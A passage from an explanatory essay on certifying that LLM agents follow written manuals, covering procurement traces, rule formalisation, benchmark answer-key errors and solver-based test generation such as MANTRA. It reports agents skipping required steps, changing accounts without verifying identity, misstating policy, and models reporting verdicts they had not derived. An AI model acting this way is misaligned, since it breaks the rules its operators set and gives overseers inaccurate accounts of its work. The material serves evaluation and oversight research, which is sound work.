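# Why it is hard to certify that AI agents follow written rules, and what partial assurance can establish

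## What certifying an agent's compliance would require

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools. It receives a request, calls functions that look up or change records, reads the results, and continues until it finishes the task or gives up. Companies use agents in customer service, purchasing and other office work, and often instruct them by giving them the manual that a human employee would get. An agent complies if it follows the rules in that manual. To certify its compliance, an accountable body must state, based on evidence that others can inspect, that the agent follows the whole manual in all of its work, or that it fails at no more than a known rate.

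A good score on a set of tests is much less than that, and a small purchase is enough to show the gap.

### One purchase, two traces

*MANTRA* (2026), by Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, describes a system that derives compliance tests from manuals. In one example from the paper, Maya Torres needs a monitor, and her company leaves the purchase to an agent. The company's procurement manual says that the buyer, in this case the agent, must first check the inventory. If the item is in stock, the buyer assigns a warehouse picker to fetch it. The buyer may create a purchase order only if the item is out of stock, and only after consulting an older system called the legacy portal. The monitor is in stock, the request is still open, and nobody has created a purchase order yet.

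The agent has one tool for each of these steps. Here are two records of what it might do:

```
Trace A
  1. check_inventory(Dell UltraSharp U2723QE)   result: in stock
  2. assign_warehouse_picker(HWM2741, 1)        result: picker assigned

Trace B
  1. assign_warehouse_picker(HWM2741, 1)        result: picker assigned
  2. check_inventory(Dell UltraSharp U2723QE)   result: in stock
```

Trace A complies and Trace B does not, but both leave the company's database in the same state, with one picker assigned and no purchase order. This is because an inventory check only reads records. A grader that compares final states therefore gives both runs full marks. The agent in Trace B was lucky, because if the shelf had been empty, it would have sent someone to fetch a monitor that wasn't there. The same problem arises in the manual's other branch, where a purchase order that the agent creates without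 opening the legacy portal can be identical, field for field, to one it creates after checking the portal.

Two studies suggest that this happens often in practice, though how often depends on what counts as a violation. Both use versions of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks scored mainly on whether the agent reached the right end state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on the airline and retail tasks, then had GPT-5 check each full transcript against the policy. Between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks) of the reported successes contained at least one violation. Excluding those successes also changed the ranking of models. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (0.68 to 0.61), but a lower rate when only successes without violations counted (0.16 to 0.27).

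Some of these violations do not resemble Trace B, because Cao and colleagues also count misstating the policy to the customer, misreporting data, misreading the customer's wishes and leaving a question unanswered. They checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them. This is decent support for the flags, but checking only flagged cases cannot reveal violations the judge missed.

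In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had earned a perfect score. Their software found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). Many of the violations were minor. The most common kind across all the Claude runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the agent's instructions forbid. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two double-booked flights but told the customer that her itinerary now made more sense, which broke a ban on subjective comments. It also never re-read the bookings to confirm the cancellations, though this is a doubtful violation because the requirement to re-read came from a plan that the software had predicted for the task. The study also found serious failures. In seven instances, o4-mini made account changes without verifying the customer's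 identity.

The percentages are uncertain, but even if they are wrong, nobody can tell from the final state whether an agent followed a rule about the order of steps or about a step that changes no records.

A trace can also leave things out. Ordinary logs list which tools the agent called and with which parameters, but Cao and colleagues point out that a reader cannot tell from such a log whether what the agent told the user matched the data it had read. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes agents that solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returns a plausible wrong value. Some of them then use a different value, often the correct one, without calling the calculator again or noting the error. The log contains both numbers but no step between them, so a reader can only guess whether the agent noticed the fault.

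### The object of the claim

The source document is the manual, policy, contract or law, written in ordinary language, that the agent is supposed to follow. In this case, it is the procurement manual.

The system under assessment is the whole deployment, which includes the model and its prompt, documents, tools, permissions and environment. If the company swaps the model, or lets the agent approve larger orders, it has a different deployment. Conditions outside the model can affect even simple scores. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* notes that a step limit or a server failure can cut an agent off before it finishes, and a benchmark may still count the run as a wrong answer.

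One complete episode of the agent's work is a run, and the trace is the record of that run: messages, tool calls and results. For the tool calls alone, Anand and colleagues write a trace as a sequence

$$\tau = [(t_0, a_0), (t_1, a_1), \ldots, (t_{l-1}, a_{l-1})]$$

where $t_i$ is the tool called at step $i$ and $a_i$ holds its arguments.

A formal rule is a requirement from the source document, rewritten so that a program can decide whether a trace satisfies it. "Check the inventory first" might become

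$$\forall j\;\bigl(t_j = \text{assign picker} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, i<j:\; t_i = \text{check inventory}\bigr)$$

The rule requires an inventory check before every picker assignment. Trace A satisfies it, and Trace B breaks it at the first step. An agent's plan $\pi$ satisfies a property $\varphi$ if the finite trace it produces does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation $\pi \models \varphi$ for this relation.

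The formula has at least two gaps, though it looks like a fair translation of the sentence. An agent that does nothing satisfies it, because the formula only restricts runs that contain an assignment. It also ignores the arguments, so checking the stock of keyboards and then assigning a picker for a monitor counts as compliant. Another candidate is the looser "some inventory check comes before some picker assignment". This version also rejects Trace B, but it accepts a run in which the agent assigns a picker, checks the inventory, and assigns a picker again. A person reading the manual would not see any of these as open questions.

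### Test, proof, certificate, assurance case

People often run these four together, and each supports a different claim about Maya's monitor.

A passed test is a single event in which the deployment handled a particular request and a check on the outcome returned a pass. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this work, defines testing narrowly, as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Even for a single request, the check's verdict can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool-using agents, writes $\mathcal{E}(\tau)$ for the automatic verdict on a trace and $\mathcal{H}(\tau)$ for the verdict of an expert who reads it. Every benchmark relies on the two being equal, and the audit looks for traces where they differ. Trace B would be one of them under a final-state grader. A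 test suite, meaning a fixed and named set of tasks with checks, collects many such events, but its result applies only to those tasks unless a further argument extends it.

A proof shows that a formal statement follows from stated assumptions. Suppose the company installs a gate, a component that inspects each proposed tool call, and programs it to refuse a picker assignment until an inventory check has returned "in stock" for the same item. An engineer could then prove that no trace passing through the gate breaks the ordering rule, whatever the model does. Unlike a test, the proof covers runs that nobody has tried. But it concerns the formal rule and a description of the gate, so it would still hold if the rule were a bad translation of the manual, or if the inventory database were wrong about what is on the shelf.

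Computer scientists commonly use "verification" for proofs of this kind, but the ISO/IEC standard uses it for confirming, through objective evidence, that a claim about past events or existing results is true. The standard uses "validation" for claims about an intended future use. A supplier that calls its purchasing agent verified could therefore mean that it has such a proof, or that evidence has confirmed a claim about the agent's past results.

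ISO's *conformity assessment* page describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a requirement can be any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general, so a body could properly certify only that an agent logs its tool calls, without assessing it against the rest of its manual. The vocabulary does not define "conformity" and expressly does not address compliance. The IEC, the standards body for electrical technology, adds to its definition of certification that such assurance does not in itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. Legal certification schemes set their own conditions.

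A certificate can rest on the reasoning in an assurance case. The glossary entry *assurance case* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes this as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. Test results and proofs enter it as evidence. The explicit assumptions are the useful part, because readers can see from them where to challenge the argument. But an assurance case can have the right form and still be weak. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the standard for assurance cases, covers their structure but places no requirement on the quality of their content.

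### Full certification as an argument

Take the largest claim that the company might want: this deployment follows the whole procurement manual. An assurance case for it needs five premises.

1. **The formal rules match the source document and leave none of it out.** Whoever translates the manual can drop a condition without noticing, as the formula above dropped the item.

2. **The evidence about behaviour extends to every run, or it yields a valid risk bound.** (A risk bound is a statement that the probability of a violation is at most a given value, at a given confidence, for a named distribution of tasks.) Tests sample some requests, and next month's requests may differ from all of them.

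3. **For each rule, a program can decide it from the available records, a gate can enforce it, or competent judgement can settle it.** A ban on subjective comments has no exact test, and for other rules the trace may lack the one fact that matters.

4. **The separate results combine into a claim about the whole document.** Small risks add up: the software of Sharma and colleagues extracted 68 rules on output and 36 on the sequence of steps for one airline agent, and if all one knows is that each rule fails in at most 1% of runs, the sum exceeds 100% and bounds nothing.

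5. **The system in use is still the one that the assessors examined, and someone answers for the claim.** A supplier can replace the model behind an unchanged product name, after which the evidence describes a system that nobody is running.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. The runs follow the formal rules (premises 2 to 4), following those rules amounts to following the manual (premise 1), and the agent now handling Maya's request is the one the evidence is about (premise 5). If premise 2 holds only as a risk bound, the conclusion is also only a bound, such as "at most 1 run in 100 breaks the manual, for requests like last year's".

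The premises need different kinds of support, and extra support for one doesn't strengthen the others. Ten thousand more test runs would strengthen premise 2 but not premise 1, because every run is checked against the same possibly faulty rules. The proof about the gate fully establishes premise 2 for one rule, but the manual has others. Premise 5 depends mostly on change control and contracts. For premise 1, the direction of the error also matters. A formal rule that is too loose lets Trace B through and makes the certificate false. If the rule is too strict, it rejects runs that a reasonable manager would accept, which is a practical drawback but leaves the certificate true.

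Nobody seems close to establishing all five premises. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents and found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan for a whole task. Anand and colleagues state that their tests are not a full formal certification of compliance with the original document. A company can still narrow its claim until it can establish the premises. For example, the claim "Since 1 October, no picker assignment has gone through this gate without an earlier in-stock result for the same item" needs one formal rule, a correct gate, a complete log and a person who signs. The company would have to argue separately that the agent can assign a picker only through the gate.

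## Turning a written document into formal rules

The procurement manual is written for people, so someone must rewrite it as formal rules before a program can check a trace against it. Drafting these rules is now cheap. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's steps while it works. A language model wrote the checks for a simulated telecom company's support policy at a cost of about $2. But Premise 1 requires the rules to match the manual and leave none of it out, and it is often impossible to tell from the manual alone whether they do.

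### One clause, two rules

The manual lets the buyer create a purchase order only if the item is out of stock, and only after consulting the legacy portal. Suppose Maya Torres now needs five monitors for her team, and the warehouse has three. The agent does this:

```
Trace C
  1. check_inventory(monitor)             result: 3 in stock
  2. consult_legacy_portal(monitor)       result: no earlier order
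  3. create_purchase_order(monitor, 5)    result: order created
```

Whether it complied depends on what "out of stock" means. For an order at step $j$, let $s_j$ be the stock reported by the latest earlier check of the same item, and $n_j$ the number of units ordered. One engineer takes the phrase to mean an empty shelf. Another takes it to mean too few units to fill the order:

$$R_1:\quad \forall j\;\bigl(t_j = \text{create order} \;\Rightarrow\; s_j = 0\bigr)$$

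$$R_2:\quad \forall j\;\bigl(t_j = \text{create order} \;\Rightarrow\; s_j < n_j\bigr)$$

Both engineers add the same condition about the portal, and Trace C meets it. If nobody checked the item's stock beforehand, the order violates both rules.

$R_1$ rejects Trace C because three monitors are on the shelf, and $R_2$ accepts it because three is fewer than five. Either engineer could defend the choice. $R_1$ follows the ordinary meaning of "in stock" and stops the company from buying monitors while it still has some. $R_2$ avoids an impossible instruction, since if three monitors counted as "in stock", the buyer would have to send a picker for five monitors when only three are on the shelf.

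A sensible clerk might instead have the picker fetch three monitors and then order two. $R_1$ rejects that order, and so does $R_2$, since three is not less than two. A rule that accepts it would have to compare the stock with the number Maya asked for, which is in her message but need not appear in any tool call.

$R_2$ allows every order that $R_1$ allows, as well as others, so $R_2$ is too loose if the company meant $R_1$, and $R_1$ is too strict if it meant $R_2$. More test runs would not show which rule the company meant.

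People who write such code by hand have the same problem. In an experiment by Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti, programmers coded the same speed-limit law, and their programs issued very different numbers of tickets. Even for a rule as simple as a numerical limit, a program that writes tickets has to settle further questions, such as whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or many.

### What a translation loses or adds

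Some requirements have no threshold, such as "respond as soon as possible," an example from Bhat and colleagues. A programmer can leave the rule out or pick a deadline that nobody approved. Broad prohibitions cause similar trouble. One policy from a set of tests called AgentSafetyBench prohibits agents from calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, without defining what is necessary. Bhat and colleagues used a system to generate checks from this and other policies. The checks raised the agent's safety score from 48.75% to 58.34%, but its helpfulness on tasks that it could have completed safely fell from 98.24% to 95.38%. When the system also derived checks from each user's request, safety rose to 72.31% and helpfulness on those tasks fell to 89.26%. Bhat and colleagues attribute the loss to checks that err on the side of caution when the policy is vague.

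The share of rules that can be formally tested varies widely between documents. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract rules from four governance documents and mark each rule as testable if an objective pass-or-fail check could exist for it. The models marked as testable 85.7% of the rules from the US medical-privacy regulation (HIPAA), 75.0% from Microsoft's standard for responsible AI, 43.6% from NIST's risk-management framework, and 33.3% from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act. Datla and colleagues report a total of 427 distinct rules, 58.8% of them testable, but their counts for the four documents add up to 385 rules, about 62% of them testable. By either count, about 40% of the rules have no obvious formal version, and for the AI Act articles the share is about two-thirds.

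When a rule has exceptions, the translator must decide what the program should assume if the facts don't show whether one applies. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines a tax problem in which Alice may claim an allowance for her father Bob unless one of several exceptions applies, such as Bob having filed a joint return. The problem doesn't specify whether he did. The formal rules assume that an exception doesn't apply unless it has been proved, so Alice gets the allowance. This default is reasonable, but it comes from the program rather than the tax rules, and a careful tax adviser would ask Bob whether he had filed jointly.

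The translator also needs to know which rule takes priority when two conflict. Xiao and Cai describe a procedure for reviewing accounts suspected of referral abuse. One account scored four points for "No Violation" and three for "Misleading Ad Copy", a category that requires closing the account. Under the original wording, the highest-scoring category applied, so the account stayed open. The maintainers then changed the wording to give priority to categories that require closure, so the same facts now lead to the account being closed. The maintainers called the change a clarification, but Xiao and Cai count it as an amendment because it altered the written selection rule.

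A program can easily mishandle an inexact cross-reference that a human reader would repair. One benchmark gives models a US self-employment tax form that refers to "line 4" where the form shows a line 4c. If the two are the same, a business loss of $1,706 produces a tax of −$261.02 at that step. The benchmark's own program returns zero because it applies a rule for earnings under $400 that is missing from the supplied text. A passage can also depend on the sentences around it. Datla and colleagues found that extracting rules one sentence at a time gave underspecified results when a clause relied on nearby qualifiers, and that whole paragraphs worked best. Extracting rules by paragraph still misses definitions that appear many pages away.

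A formal rule that requires a single action can't faithfully represent a procedure that allows discretion. In another procedure that Xiao and Cai looked at, for suspected traffic spoofing, suspension is the default for a medium-risk case, but an investigator may decide that a warning is enough. The benchmark built on this procedure contains 50 medium-risk cases that ended in suspension and 39 that ended in a warning. A rule that requires suspension would count all 39 warnings as errors, while one that allows either action would accept them all, including any that an investigator gave carelessly.

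The hardest requirements to translate are those the document leaves unstated. An airline's baggage policy, for example, gives some passengers free allowances without stating which bags they cover. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) encoded such a policy as a logic program and used a solver that returns every answer consistent with the rules. It returned two or three answers in 94 of 300 cases. Xiao and Cai calculated that one passenger in the same benchmark would pay $1,019 or $949, depending on whether the allowance covers a 69-pound bag. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the lowest cost, which most passengers would agree with but which isn't in the policy.

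Bhat and colleagues found a similar gap in their telecom policy, which allowed a customer to add "at most 2GB" of data where the benchmark required exactly 2GB. They ran the agent on ten training tasks, looked for rules that the benchmark enforced but the policy lacked, and added them to the policy. Success on 114 separate tasks rose from 42.11% to 71.10%, which shows how much an incomplete document can lower an agent's performance. However, they found the missing rules by using the benchmark as an answer key. A company has no such key for its own unwritten rules and would have to ask the employees who know them.

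### How well language models translate

Contracts are a good test, because lawyers write them carefully and people rely on the exact words. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, took examples from a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from an agreement, $P$, with a statement about it, $H$. The original labels recorded how people interpret the text. Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample by strict logic:

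- $P$ entails $H$ if $P \land \neg H$ cannot hold.
- $P$ contradicts $H$ if $P \land H$ cannot hold.
- The pair is neutral in every other case.

Under these definitions, 71 examples moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, while only 14 moved from neutral to entailment. The paper's text gives the size of the relabelled sample as 400, but its table adds up to 500, so the shares are uncertain. In one passage from the study, the recipient must use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this doesn't entail that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, because nothing in the passage establishes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Readers supply that assumption without noticing, but a formal version of the contract has to state it for the conclusion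 to follow.

People also found the strict labels hard to apply. Two annotators agreed on 81% of examples, and most of their disagreements were over whether a passage entailed the statement or left it open. A logician settled those cases.

Wang and colleagues then had five language models translate the passages and statements into first-order logic, and passed the formulas to Z3, an SMT solver. Such a solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, and gives an example when they can. They also asked each model to reach a verdict from the formulas by itself. The accuracies were:

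| Model | Verdict from the solver | Verdict from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1% | 58.6% |

Answering "neutral" every time would score 48%. Z3 does not introduce errors in reading a contract, so the low figures in the middle column mainly reflect incomplete or wrong formulas and code that did not express them properly. The models did better without the solver, but this is weak evidence that they had understood their own formulas. Wang and colleagues found that all five models reported verdicts that contradicted the solver's result, without having carried out the formal reasoning. A model can reach the right label by skipping over the gap in its translation, as a human reader would, but the gap remains in the formula that a gate or test suite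 would run.

The strongest of the five models did much better than the rest, and newer models would probably do better still. But if trained annotators disagree on 19% of the examples, a higher score would partly reflect closer agreement with one logician.

Datla and colleagues built a longer pipeline around the same step. It splits a document into paragraphs and can pick out sentences with words that signal a duty or prohibition. A language model then fills in a fixed form for each rule, recording who it applies to, under what conditions, with what exceptions, what it requires and what evidence would show compliance. A second model looks for missing or conflicting entries, a third makes small repairs, and a final stage removes duplicates. To test the result, two people annotated each passage in a sample by hand, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

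In their abstract, Datla and colleagues describe the extracted rules as a close match to this human work. That description is fair for finding the passages that contain rules, but harder to defend for the content of the rules. The pipeline found passages with an F1 score between 0.75 and 0.84, a measure lowered by both missed passages and false finds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between its completed forms and the human ones averaged only 0.24 to 0.30, depending on the document. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini with the reviewing and repairing stages reached 0.39, and 0.43 for the conditions alone. Harmless rewording can lower similarity scores, so these results don't show that most of the rules were wrong. Still, the pipeline is much better at locating a rule than at restating it the way a careful person would.

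Removing duplicates can also lose a requirement. The pipeline extracted two duties from the AI Act: to verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias, and to ensure that the records of processing state why sensitive data were necessary. Datla and colleagues treat these as one obligation, and the pipeline merged them. But a provider that wrote a memo showing why other data would not suffice, and left its processing records blank, would meet the first duty but violate the second.

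Nair and colleagues separated translating a policy from applying it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one logic program for each policy, other models only extracted the facts of each case, and a solver did the reasoning. On the airline cases, three large models reached 94 to 100% accuracy with this method, compared with at most 38% when they read the policy and answered directly. Some of this success depends on a rule that Nair and colleagues supplied, because the program included the lowest-cost instruction. On the income tax cases, all four models, ranging from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, scored exactly 31%. Since such different models got the same score, the likely cause is the program they shared, and Nair and colleagues say that their translations have known gaps in some domains. The solver returned a single answer for each of the 300 tax cases even though most were wrong, so a single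 answer is not evidence that the encoding is correct.

The method brought no consistent gain for workplace conduct rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. These rules are simple, and the model that extracts the facts must still do the difficult part, which is judging whether a described situation breaks them.

### Mistakes in published answer keys

Some of the tax benchmark's answers are also wrong. A benchmark on policy compliance usually contains someone's formal version of the policy, written as a program that computes the reference answers or checks the agent's work. Xiao and Cai audited nine such public benchmarks by tracing answers back to the source text, running the programs and testing them on constructed cases.

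In the tax benchmark, RuleArena Tax, a form tells the taxpayer to subtract line 21 from line 18 and to enter zero if the result is zero or less. In one case the subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090. The benchmark's program carried the negative number forward and turned a debt of $703 into a refund of $387. If $t$ is the tax before credits, $c$ the credits, $o$ other taxes and $p$ payments already made, the two versions are

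$$a_{\text{old}} = (t-c)+o-p, \qquad a_{\text{floor}} = \max(0,\,t-c)+o-p$$

Restoring the zero floor changed 27 of the 300 answers. A separate program in the same benchmark, which analyses individual rules, already applied the floor. The correction cut Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 accepted answers to 4. It cannot explain the 31% that Nair and colleagues obtained on these cases, because 27 answers can change a score by at most nine percentage points.

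Alice's tax case shows how a faulty translation can pass a test. The statute grants $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent, so Alice should get $4,000 for herself and Bob. The benchmark's program found two proofs that Bob was a dependent, counted him twice, and left out Alice's own allowance. The total still came to $4,000 and the tax to $25,055.08, which the scorer accepted. When Xiao and Cai removed only the duplicate proof, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax rose to $25,675.08. Fixing one error therefore makes the output worse, and someone relying on test results to maintain the program would probably undo the fix.

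Another program from the same collection, DeonticBench, had tax brackets without their lower limits. It derived the correct tax of $7,208 for a couple's return, but also derived $5,820 and $964 from the same facts. The test checked only whether $7,208 could be derived. Xiao and Cai screened 618 DeonticBench programs and found discrepancies in 20, although the scorer accepted the output of all 618. For most of the 20, nobody has shown a wrong final answer on a released case. The risk would come from reusing such a program to gate an agent's actions or to explain a decision, on facts that its test cases don't cover.

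A scheduling task in WorkArena++, a set of simulated office tasks, requires gaps of at most one hour between consecutive requests. The checking code applies this limit only to tasks of type "tight" and allows 24 hours for all others. This task has the type "tight priority", so the code accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap. In TheAgentCompany, another set of office tasks, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment costs and whether their budgets cover it. The code checks only the totals. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with correct totals but all three budget judgements reversed, and these got full marks.

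In PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent's recorded actions broke a policy, the auditors found 279 groups of identical inputs with opposite labels, involving 780 of 59,997 records. In one pair, the policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent clicks a certain link when the risk level is high. Both records list the same 18 lines of actions, but only one is labeled a violation. The labels may be wrong, or the summaries of the runs may have left out whatever made the difference. Either way, no formal rule based only on these records can match both labels. Even in the stricter version of the test set, which splits the data differently, any method that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 labels.

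Wrong answers can also mislead an agent that uses them. A program in OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, applied an exemption once where the benchmark's own annotations allowed two claims. The benchmark then gave models the resulting amounts as solved steps in later problems. Xiao and Cai fixed the answers to some open questions about ownership and eligibility and gave three models 69 such problems. Haiku 5.5 solved 50 with the published amounts, 68 with recalculated amounts, and all 69 with no amounts. The other two models' scores barely changed when the amounts were corrected (66 to 68, and 65 to 64), but they also solved all 69 when they received no amounts.

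Xiao and Cai used language models to help compare their findings with the source texts, and no separate human or domain expert adjudicated the results. They also chose benchmarks and cases because they were accessible and looked promising, so their counts don't measure how common such errors are. Anybody with the code can still check some of the findings by recomputing the zero floor, reading the 24-hour limit or searching for identical inputs, and the relevant instructions are explicit. The readings of what a clause in a bankruptcy statute covers deserve more caution, and Xiao and Cai leave several of these open.

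### What automatic checks catch

One response is to have a solver search the rules for contradictions. Datla and colleagues encode extracted rules as logical constraints and look for situations in which one rule requires an action that another forbids. If the procurement manual required the buyer to order every out-of-stock item the same day, but also banned orders above $5,000 without a director's signature, a solver could find a case where the buyer must break one of the rules, such as when an out-of-stock item costs more than $5,000 and the director is absent. A person must then find out whether the conflict comes from the manual or from the translation, and decide which rule should give way. The check also misses any error that leaves the rules consistent, and neither $R_1$ nor $R_2$ contradicts anything else in the manual. Accidentally leaving out a requirement can even make the rules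 easier to satisfy.

Paraphrase probes, used in the pipeline of Datla and colleagues, test whether small changes to the wording of a clause change the rule extracted from it. If "only after consulting the portal" and "not before consulting the portal" lead to different rules, the translation is unreliable. But a model that reads "out of stock" as "empty shelf" every time will pass the probe even if the company meant something else. Comparing two separately generated encodings, which some builders of test suites do, also fails to catch a misreading that both encodings share.

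*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translation of a sentence into logic without using a language model as the checker. The system parses the sentence with a hand-built grammar of English, derives the logical formulas that the grammar permits, and uses a solver to test whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of them. It certifies the translation if it finds a match, rejects it if it has searched every permitted reading without finding one, and abstains if the search was incomplete or the sentence contains a construction it can't handle. This should catch dropped negations and mistaken connectives, which are common errors in machine translation into logic.

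Clark and Katz report near-perfect accuracy when the system gave a verdict on a translation. This result may not carry over to contracts, because three of their four test sets are established reasoning benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues describe one of these, ProofWriter, as synthetic or simplified language. The system's feedback also helped a language model repair its rejected translations. The model succeeded in 4.8% of cases without feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when it saw the closest reading that the grammar allowed.

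A certified formula is one legitimate reading of the sentence, and there may be others. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that all of them read the same one, and the system accepts a formula for either. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in such collections had more than one legitimate reading. The grammar also works on sentence structure, so it would turn "out of stock" into a single predicate without specifying whether three monitors for an order of five satisfy it, which is exactly where $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ.

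The strongest guarantee available is a proof that a checker does what its specification says. Bhat and colleagues have a language model write three things in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs: a formal specification of the rule, a short program that tests for compliance, and a proof that the two always agree. For a program $\text{check}$ and a specification $\text{Spec}$, the proof has to establish

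$$\forall x:\quad \text{check}(x) = \text{true} \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \text{Spec}(x)$$

If the proof fails, the model tries again. This rules out a whole class of mistakes. Had somebody written "at most one hour" as the specification for the scheduling task, a checker that allowed 24 hours could not have passed. The method also works in practice: on the 114 telecom tasks, an agent with Lean-proved checks succeeded 83.77% of the time, against 87.70% with checks in Python that people had validated by hand and 32.17% with no checks. (Both sets of checks included the rules learned from training tasks and others drawn from the user's request.)

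Like the proof about the gate, though, this one starts from the specification, so Lean would accept a correct checker for either $R_1$ or $R_2$. The paper's examples from a simulated shop show how small the difference can be. One check allows a refund for a cancelled order only to the original payment source. The specification in the Lean example allows the original payment method or a gift card, and a table of rules has "an existing gift card". These may be rules for different situations, but a checker could be proved correct for any of them, and a customer without a gift card would get different treatment under the last two.

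Someone therefore has to compare the specification with the text. Bhat and colleagues had a person do this for each sentence of the telecom policy, and that person found no mismatch in any of the 20 rules. The main practical benefit of the proofs is that reading 20 short specifications is far less work than inspecting all the checking code. But this was one short policy for a simulated company, and a person checking contracts would face the kind of question on which Wang and colleagues' annotators disagreed in 19% of cases.

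The comparison also can't reveal a rule that the document lacks. A specification that said "at most 2GB" would have matched the original telecom policy but missed what the benchmark required. Bhat and colleagues list implicit rules as a remaining limitation of their system. For the procurement manual, the reader should know what the purchasing department does when three of five monitors are in stock, and have the authority to add the answer to the manual.

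## Deriving tests from a manual and checking them with a solver

A company that cannot prove it has translated a manual correctly can still translate it twice, in two different forms, and look for disagreements. MANTRA, which Anand and colleagues built at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, uses this approach. It takes a manual and a list of the agent's tools and produces tests, each with a request and a set of checks on the agent's trace. A language model writes the checks and separately writes a second description of the same passage, and an SMT solver compares the two. An ordinary program can then grade any number of traces against the finished test without using a language model.

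### From a passage to a test

MANTRA first splits the manual by chapter, section and paragraph until each chunk is below a length limit. A language model then processes each chunk together with the table of contents and links it to any chunks it refers to, explicitly or implicitly, producing a graph of the document. A short manual on company operations yields 12 chunks, and a long one on airline cabin safety yields 121.

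To write a test, MANTRA usually picks two to four chunks. It counts how often it has used each chunk and is more likely to pick those it has used less. It also tends to pick clusters of linked chunks, because a random choice can force unrelated topics into one request. In one random sample of six chunks, the model had to write a single request from passages on bomb handling, rapid decompression, final descent and three other topics.

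The model then selects the tools that matter for the sampled chunks and writes four scenarios. Each scenario contains the request the agent will see and a value for each relevant fact. In Maya Torres's case, the monitor is in stock, which the agent can check with a tool. The agent cannot look up whether her request is still open or whether a purchase order already exists, so the request states both.

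For each scenario, the model writes checks in a small formal language. These are four of the available forms:

| Check | A trace passes if |
|---|---|
| call(x) | it contains the call x |
| no_call(x) | it does not contain x |
| precedes(x, y) | it contains both calls, and some x comes before some y |
| after(x, y) | every x in it has an earlier y |

A check can specify some of a tool's arguments and allow any value for the others. The rule formalised earlier for Maya's order corresponds to `after(assign picker, check inventory)`, and the looser alternative corresponds to `precedes(check inventory, assign picker)`. An agent that does nothing fails only the `precedes` check.

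In a separate step, the model reads the same chunks and writes what Anand and colleagues call a world model. It lists the facts that can change and gives each tool a precondition, which must hold before the call, and an effect. For Maya's passage, it amounts to this:

| Tool | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| check inventory | none | inventory checked |
| consult legacy portal | none | portal consulted |
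| assign picker | inventory checked | picker assigned |
| create purchase order | item out of stock, portal consulted | order created |

The checks are specific to one scenario and use its names and quantities, while the world model covers the whole passage and applies to all four scenarios. A check can require a call, but a world model only restricts when a call may happen, so an empty trace satisfies any world model.

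### The forward query

The solver, Z3, needs the comparison as a set of constraints. MANTRA represents an unknown trace by variables for the tool called at each step, its arguments, and the state of the world before and after. It allows at most $h$ steps, with $h = 16$ in the published runs, and fills up shorter traces with steps that do nothing. The precondition for assigning a picker becomes

$$\bigwedge_{i=0}^{h-1}\bigl(t_i = \text{assign picker} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{inventory checked}_i = \text{true}\bigr)$$

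If Z3 finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values describe a trace. If it proves that there are none, no trace of up to 16 steps has the property being tested. This is called bounded checking. With only four tools, there are about 4.3 billion possible sequences of 16 calls, and the solver can rule them all out without running any. Bounded checking misses a conflict that first appears at step 17. Anand and colleagues chose 16 because most of their tests need only a few steps and because proofs that no trace exists take much longer at higher limits.

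Let $\Phi(C)$ stand for the constraints from a scenario's checks and $\Phi(W)$ for those from the world model. The obvious query is $\Phi(C) \land \neg\Phi(W)$, which looks for a trace that passes the checks but violates the world model. In practice this was too coarse, because the solver could violate the world model in ways that had nothing to do with the real disagreement. MANTRA therefore splits the world model into three parts. $\Phi_{\text{pre}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{post}}$ contain the preconditions and effects of the tools that the checks name, and $\Phi_{\text{bg}}$ contains all the constraints on the other tools. The forward query is

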